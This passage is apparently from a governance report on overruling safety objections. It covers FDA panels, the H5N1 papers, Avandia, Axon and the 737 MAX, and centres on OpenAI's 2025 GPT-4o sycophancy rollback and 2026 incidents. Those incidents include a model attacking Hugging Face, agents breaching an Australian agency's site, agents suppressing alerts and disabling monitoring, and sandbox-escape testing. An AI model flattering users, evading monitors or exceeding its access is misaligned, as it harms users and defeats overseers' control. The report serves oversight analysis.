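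Individual cases support both sides. In November 2020 an FDA panel voted on whether the main trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, was primary evidence that it worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021, and three panel members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, which may matter when weighing its findings. The manufacturer dropped the drug in 2024 to invest elsewhere, so that decision did not settle whether the panel was right.

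A body can follow every vote of its advisory panels and still make a mistake. The FDA followed its panels both times on the weight-loss drug lorcaserin, refusing approval after a 9–5 vote against the drug in 2010 and granting approval after an 18–4 vote in favour in 2012. In 2020 it asked the manufacturer to withdraw lorcaserin because a long trial had found slightly more cancers among people taking it.

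The biggest difference between the FDA and an AI company is their incentives. The FDA earns no profit from approving a drug and draws heavy criticism when a drug it approved harms people. When an AI company's chief executive overrules a safety group, the company usually gains revenue. The rate at which the FDA departs from its advisers' recommendations is therefore weak evidence of how often AI companies would override theirs, or in which direction.

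### Two close votes and later evidence

In late 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus leave out key details. The research teams had altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, and the board feared somebody might copy the work. In March 2012 the board considered revised versions. It unanimously supported publishing the paper by Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group, and voted 12–6 for publishing the one by Ron Fouchier's group after some clarifications. Both papers appeared that year.

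Between the two decisions, the board received new information. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that no ferret had died after catching the altered virus through the air. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, wrote to the National Institutes of Health to complain that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers in a way that favoured publication. A majority can change its mind for good reasons even in an unbalanced meeting, and no one can tell from the vote count alone whether the reasons or the imbalance changed the result.

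No one is publicly known to have used the Fouchier paper to cause harm. This supports the twelve only weakly, because the dissenters feared a rare event, and a published method, like published model weights, remains available indefinitely. In 2014 the US government paused funding for similar experiments after accidents with other pathogens in government laboratories. The pause showed that officials had come to share some of the worry about the research itself, but it could not undo the papers' publication.

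The second close vote concerned rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Avandia. In May 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski combined the results of 42 trials and reported 43% higher odds of a heart attack among patients taking it. An outside panel voted 22–1 in July to keep it on the market. Later that year the FDA's Drug Safety Oversight Board, made up mostly of government staff, voted 8–7 to recommend the same. The FDA kept the drug on sale with a stronger warning.

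People who judged that 8–7 vote by later events would have changed their minds more than once:

- In 2010 the FDA severely restricted the drug and European regulators suspended it, so the seven seemed to have been right.
- In 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions, after independent researchers had re-examined a large trial and found no clear increase in heart attacks. The eight now looked better.
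- In 2020 Joshua Wallach and colleagues analysed data on individual patients from many trials. They found a higher overall risk of heart problems, mainly heart failure, while the increase in heart attacks was smaller than the 2007 estimate and could have been chance.

The seven may have been right that the drug was harmful but partly wrong about how. An override record listing which harm each side expected, and how large, would have let later researchers test those claims instead of arguing over who won. The eight-to-seven split was also a reason to order better evidence quickly, because one member's change of mind would have reversed the board's advice on a drug that many thousands of people were taking.

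### Axon's ethics board, 2022

Axon makes Tasers and body cameras for the police. In spring 2022 its AI ethics board voted 8–4 against even a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced that it would develop such drones for schools.

Schuett and colleagues report that Axon did not consult the board before the announcement and that nine of the board's eleven members then resigned. The earlier vote had twelve participants, so the membership may have changed in between. Axon overrode the majority's advice on the drones themselves, but it never asked the board about using them in schools, where the risks were different and arguably greater. These two problems need different remedies.

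Axon paused the project within days, apparently because of the resignations and public criticism rather than the board's vote. Resigning also used up the board's influence, because members can do it only once. Later that year, Axon announced a new body that gives feedback on a limited number of products. An AI company with a similar advisory board might bring members' objections into the open without resignations, while keeping the board advisory, by promising to publish its reasons and any dissent before it acts against a majority.

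### What past overrides cannot show

The Challenger launch is famous because people died. Testers had doubts about OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its release, and we know this partly because the company had to withdraw the update. If the launch or the update had gone well, few outsiders would have asked who had objected. Studying only cases that ended badly makes overruled objectors seem right nearly every time.

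Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 launches, with invented risks:

| | Launches | Risk of an accident | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody objected and managers went ahead | 200 | 2% | 4 |
| Nobody objected | 800 | 0.5% | 4 |

Investigators would find that four of the eight accidents followed an overruled objection, and the objectors would seem to have foreseen them. But the other 196 of the 200 overrides ended without an accident. Managers who remembered only those 196 could wrongly conclude that objections don't help predict accidents, although a launch with an objection was four times as likely to end in an accident as a launch without one.

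Estimating such a table requires a count of the overrides that went well, and few fields have one. At the STS-121 briefing, a reporter asked how often NASA had flown despite a no-go recommendation. Hale could recall at least one earlier review with such a recommendation, and nobody on the panel offered a total. The FDA comes closer to having a count because its panels vote in public, but researchers had to assemble the figures themselves and have not linked them to later harm. Projects that stopped after an objection are even harder to study.

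An AI company could start its own count by keeping every override record, including those for releases that caused no trouble, and adding the outcome when each approval expires. It would take years to collect enough serious accidents to compare, but smaller events would come sooner. After 50 overrides, the company could compare how often a reopening sign appeared with how often the majority and the objectors had each expected one. It could also ask an outsider to sample the records, because managers who know that someone will count their overrides may start to describe some of them as compromises.

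## When the override proves wrong

A body that wrongly overrules an objection has to notice the problem, stop the system, undo what it can, tell the people affected, investigate, decide who was responsible and change the rule. Most of these steps depend on something it set up before the release, such as a saved copy of the older version or logging of the system's actions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

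OpenAI has published an unusually full account of going ahead with a model update despite doubts and then reversing the decision. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. One change rewarded the model during training for the kind of answer users marked with a thumbs-up.

OpenAI's checks before the release pointed in different directions:

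- Automated tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. They seemed to like it.
- Experienced model designers talked to the model at length. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), testers had subjective doubts about a GPT-4o update, but the company chose to release it because its other results were good. None of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time, but no test before launch measured it.

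| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began the release |
| Friday 25 April | It completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | It began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | It published a detailed account and called the release "the wrong call" |

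The updated model flattered people, but it also reinforced their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour can endanger mental health. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The favourable user data were weaker evidence than they looked. People may give more thumbs-up to a model that helps them or to one that flatters them, so the A/B test could not distinguish the two. OpenAI had also used such ratings in training, and the test therefore partly measured what the training had rewarded. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was overruling the testers because of the automated tests and A/B results.

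It is less clear whether this was an override of a safety objection. On OpenAI's account, the testers felt vaguely uneasy and made no claim about harm. In November 2025, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries described a sharper warning in The New York Times. They reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the update too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that is right, OpenAI overrode something close to a safety objection. A written record from before the release would show which account is more accurate.

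Later lawsuits make broader claims. By November 2026 at least eight states were suing OpenAI, according to the Associated Press. They allege that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate, encourages paranoia and has coached people to kill themselves. These unproven allegations concern the product in general rather than the April update. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide two weeks before the update, sued in August 2025, alleging that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's original safety testing. Because of that timing, a ruling in their favour would not show that the update caused harm.

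### Noticing the mistake

A body is unlikely to notice a mistake unless somebody is looking for the harm the objectors predicted. OpenAI discovered the GPT-4o problem within days, partly because it was reading feedback from very many users. A model in training has no customers to report problems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

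OpenAI now requires monitoring when it uses reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds about 20% to the computing cost. Managers under budget pressure will be tempted to switch it off, so the body that required it should hear about any exception.

Monitoring also fails if the model can interfere with it. In its lawsuit, California cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The people who run the monitors should therefore keep them and their logs on systems the model cannot reach.

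### Stopping the system

Once there is an alert, someone on duty needs the authority to stop the system and a switch that works. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that in the training incident of 20 September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

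According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI has since built Control Room, which lets a researcher or a monitoring system stop a job within 35 seconds. With it, the September run could have ended in under 19 minutes if the person who acknowledged the alert had ordered a stop at once. Nearly all of that time would have passed before the order, so OpenAI would gain more from faster detection than from reducing the 35 seconds to zero.

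*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) adds that all jobs lose access to the models if the Control Room service goes down. This is a safe default for research, because a stopped experiment can usually wait, but it would be a poor one for a hospital that relied on the model. OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room or said how often false alarms stop a job.

OpenAI also halted work for longer periods. No public account shows that anyone had objected to the work behind these incidents and been overruled, so they are examples only of stopping and restarting work.

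| What OpenAI stopped in 2026 | For how long | What it did before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Some frontier training, including some for Astra, after the July attack | Two weeks | Strengthened isolation, monitoring and alignment training |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Put new safety and security requirements in place |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September | Not stated |
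| Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, after 20 September | 11 days, until 1 October | Attacked its own research systems, repaired the flaws it found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems |

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources towards safety during the first of these stops. The company's post on Astra doesn't name the person or committee that ordered the pause or approved the restart, so an employee who thought training was resuming too early would not learn from it whom to approach.

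In September a spokesperson said that training would resume "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards. To test its repairs, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that there was no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. The test was demanding, but OpenAI set the standard, ran the test and judged the result.

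Outsiders could check little of this in time. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. An oversight body can avoid this by writing the conditions for resuming in advance and asking someone outside the project to confirm that the company has met them.

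The conditions for stopping need the same preparation. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the model could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet unless Boeing fixed it. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second 737 MAX crashed about three months after the estimate. If the agency had agreed in advance on the level of risk that would ground an aircraft, it would have had to explain why this estimate was acceptable.

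### Undoing what can be undone

OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update because it still had the previous version and enough computing power to serve it. It first changed the model's instructions, which was quicker and reduced much of the harm. A company that deletes the old version, or lets customers build products that work only with the new one, may be unable to reverse an update.

Returning to an older model doesn't undo what the newer one has already done. People who acted on the newer model's bad advice need to know that the advice was unreliable. The same problem arises with code. Suppose a withdrawn model wrote 5% of the 200,000 changes a company made to its software in a month. If the company had labelled the model's work, engineers would have 10,000 changes to check. Without labels, they would have to check all 200,000 or accept that some harmful ones might remain.

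### Telling the people affected and the authorities

OpenAI had not announced the GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be subtle. Users could therefore notice a change in ChatGPT without knowing its cause. The company promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

Notifying outsiders whose systems a model has affected can be harder, since they may not know that anything happened. After OpenAI's agents breached a website of Services Australia, a government agency, the company took 84 days to notify the agency. OpenAI has now informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. To notify outsiders quickly, a company needs logs that identify the affected systems and an employee authorised to send a first warning before lawyers have settled every detail.

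Three sets of rules give deadlines for reports to the authorities:

| Rules | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after the developer discovers a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
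| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that a safety incident occurred | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | The European Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |

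The EU periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. Companies that follow the code also send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It covers:

- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights without permission
- harm from a catastrophic risk
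- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by the research organisation GovAI. An update like the one to GPT-4o would probably not meet it either. Such an update might be reportable under the EU code if somebody suffered serious harm to their mental health.

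None of these rules requires a company to report that it overrode an objection. Their deadlines also start only when the developer discovers or establishes something, so a company that monitors its models less will have less to report. The best remedy is probably to require monitoring. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises ten practices that three US agencies published in October 2026 for incidents during training and evaluation. The practices include watching for unexpected activity and confirming that a model is contained before it resumes work, but they are voluntary.

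### Investigating what the body knew

After an accident, an override record is useful mainly because it preserves the reasons for the decision, which an inquiry cannot recover if nobody wrote them down. The inquiry also needs access to staff and to logs that nobody could edit. Both are easier to arrange before anyone has something to hide. For example, under an agreement they have already made, OpenAI will show Apollo Research behaviour that its monitors flagged and records of how it intervened.

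The law does little to ensure an independent inquiry. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack, but GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an outside investigation. The inquiries into that and similar incidents were voluntary and limited in scope. In September 2026, OpenAI promised more disclosure in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published with six reports on unexpected or worrying model behaviour. The framework is useful to researchers, but it cannot replace an independent inquiry after a disputed decision because OpenAI investigates these cases itself.

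Even independent investigators find it hard to ignore how things turned out. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this hindsight bias in 1995 with a story about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. One group decided, before any flood, whether the city should pay. A second group read the same information, but also learned that the city had declined and that a flood had followed, and decided whether the city had been negligent. Both groups applied the same standard for how likely a flood had to be to justify the precaution.

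In the first group, 24% would have paid for the precaution, while 57% of the second group called the city negligent for not paying. Kamin and Rachlinski also warned a third group about hindsight bias and asked them to resist it, but the warning made no significant difference. Telling investigators to be fair is therefore unlikely to be enough.

An inquiry can limit the bias through the order in which it works:

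1. It collects the evidence as it stood on the day of the decision, including who had seen what.
2. It gives this evidence to reviewers who do not know the outcome, together with records of several overrides that went well. They judge which decisions were reasonable.
3. It asks what else the body could have found out in time, and at what cost.
4. It checks whether managers kept the conditions they had promised.
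5. Only then does it study the accident.

The second step is impossible if everyone has read about the accident in the news. The reviewers can still ask the same questions about comparable overrides that caused no harm. If they would have approved those on similar evidence, they should hesitate to condemn this one.

The GPT-4o decision looks poor even by this standard. OpenAI knew about the risk of sycophancy but had no test for it, and its testers had noticed something odd about the tone. The old version was working, so a delay would have done little harm. Suppose a harmful update would do 20 times as much damage as a week's delay. The stopping threshold is then 1/21, or about 4.8%, and the testers' unease could plausibly have raised the estimated risk above it. In OpenAI's defence, it thought the update was minor and may have estimated the possible damage to be much lower, but a week spent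 measuring sycophancy would have tested that assumption.

### Who answered for the 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after a single sensor gave a false reading. The majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in a September 2020 report on the aircraft that FAA managers had overruled their own technical specialists at Boeing's urging.

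In one of these disputes, specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables because they thought fragments from a failing engine could cut them. In another, specialists objected to weaker lightning protection on the 787. The managers sided with Boeing both times.

Neither objection was about MCAS, so the crashes do not show that the specialists were right. The concern about MCAS never reached the regulator in a usable form. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the design, and key FAA staff did not know how powerful the software later became.

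Boeing and prosecutors held individuals accountable for the crashes very unevenly. Boeing dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, who left with about $62 million in pay and benefits. Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. If no named person has accepted a risk beforehand, investigators tend to focus on whoever wrote the most embarrassing messages.

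Shareholders tried to hold the directors responsible. Boeing is a Delaware corporation, as is OpenAI Group PBC, and Delaware directors have a duty of oversight that goes back to the *Caremark* decision of 1996. Directors can breach it in two ways:

- They make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to the board.
- They have such a system but knowingly ignore the warnings it produces.

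To prove a breach, shareholders have to show that directors acted in bad faith, not just that they made a bad decision. This is so difficult that most of these suits fail early. In 2019, however, Delaware's Supreme Court let one go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Its board had no regular process for hearing about food safety.

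The Boeing suit resembled that case. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the directors did not discuss it regularly and that they treated the first crash mainly as a public-relations problem. In September 2021 a Delaware judge allowed the claim to proceed. The judge had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, and the parties settled before any court decided whether the directors had breached their duty. The directors' insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement to Boeing, not to the victims' families.

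### What a recorded dissent does in court

A dissent in the minutes can help the director who made it, because courts consider directors individually and the record is evidence that this director took the warning seriously. Under Delaware law, a recorded dissent automatically protects a director from liability only in particular cases, such as an unlawful dividend. After an override on safety, it would serve only as evidence.

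A recorded dissent proves that the directors in the majority were warned, so they can't later say they didn't know about the risk. But if the minutes also give the majority's reasons for disagreeing, they show that the board considered the risk in good faith, and courts rarely punish directors who did so, even when the decision turns out badly.

Shareholders can ask to inspect a company's records before they sue. Since a 2025 change in Delaware law, they mostly receive formal documents, such as minutes and papers prepared for the board. An objection that a director made only in a chat message may never reach them.

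Directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, so a person harmed by an AI company's model cannot sue them for breaching it. They have to bring an ordinary injury claim or hope that a public authority acts. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition. Besides seeking the court-ordered changes, the Attorney General wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged conduct. OpenAI says he is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

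### Punishment and the next rule

After a failed override, a company may want to punish the person who accepted the risk. Suppose it makes 30 overrides a year, each with a true risk of 1% and a benefit that justifies it. The chance of at least one accident is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

so in about one year in four it would punish somebody for a correct decision. Managers would learn that a recorded objection is dangerous to them personally. They could respond by holding back safe systems, or by asking the objector to make the point over the telephone or call it a suggestion. Some employees might also keep quiet to avoid ending a colleague's career.

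Some Boeing employees already had this kind of fear. The House committee obtained a 2016 company survey of employees who checked aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Among those who responded, 39% perceived possible undue pressure, and about 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Aviation has partly solved the problem for pilots and air traffic controllers. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the FAA. Somebody who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA collects the reports because people are less willing to confess to the FAA, which can take away their licence. An AI company could likewise have someone other than management collect its override records.

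Protecting every override would go too far, since executives could then gamble with other people's safety at no risk to themselves. A company can instead punish conduct that was wrong whatever happened next:

- keeping an objection from the higher body that should have received it
- giving decision-makers false information
- breaking the conditions of a release
- ignoring a sign that should have reopened the decision.

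A company should punish these even when no harm follows. Some managers will still make terrible judgements honestly and record them in writing. The company can take away their right to accept risks without treating them as wrongdoers. It should also compensate the people it harmed without waiting to find a guilty employee.

The last step is to change the rule. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed itself to several changes:

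- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch.
- Problems such as deception, unreliability or a harmful personality could block a launch, even if nobody could measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.

The sycophancy tests should catch a repeat of the same mistake. Letting testers' judgement block a launch is more valuable because it could also catch a problem that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its work to users. That is consistent with this 2025 rule, but it is not known whether OpenAI would have released the model without it.

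Such a rule will delay some harmless updates, because experienced testers will sometimes dislike them. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers wrongly held up one in five for a week of further tests, users would wait about one extra week a year for improvements to a product they already had.
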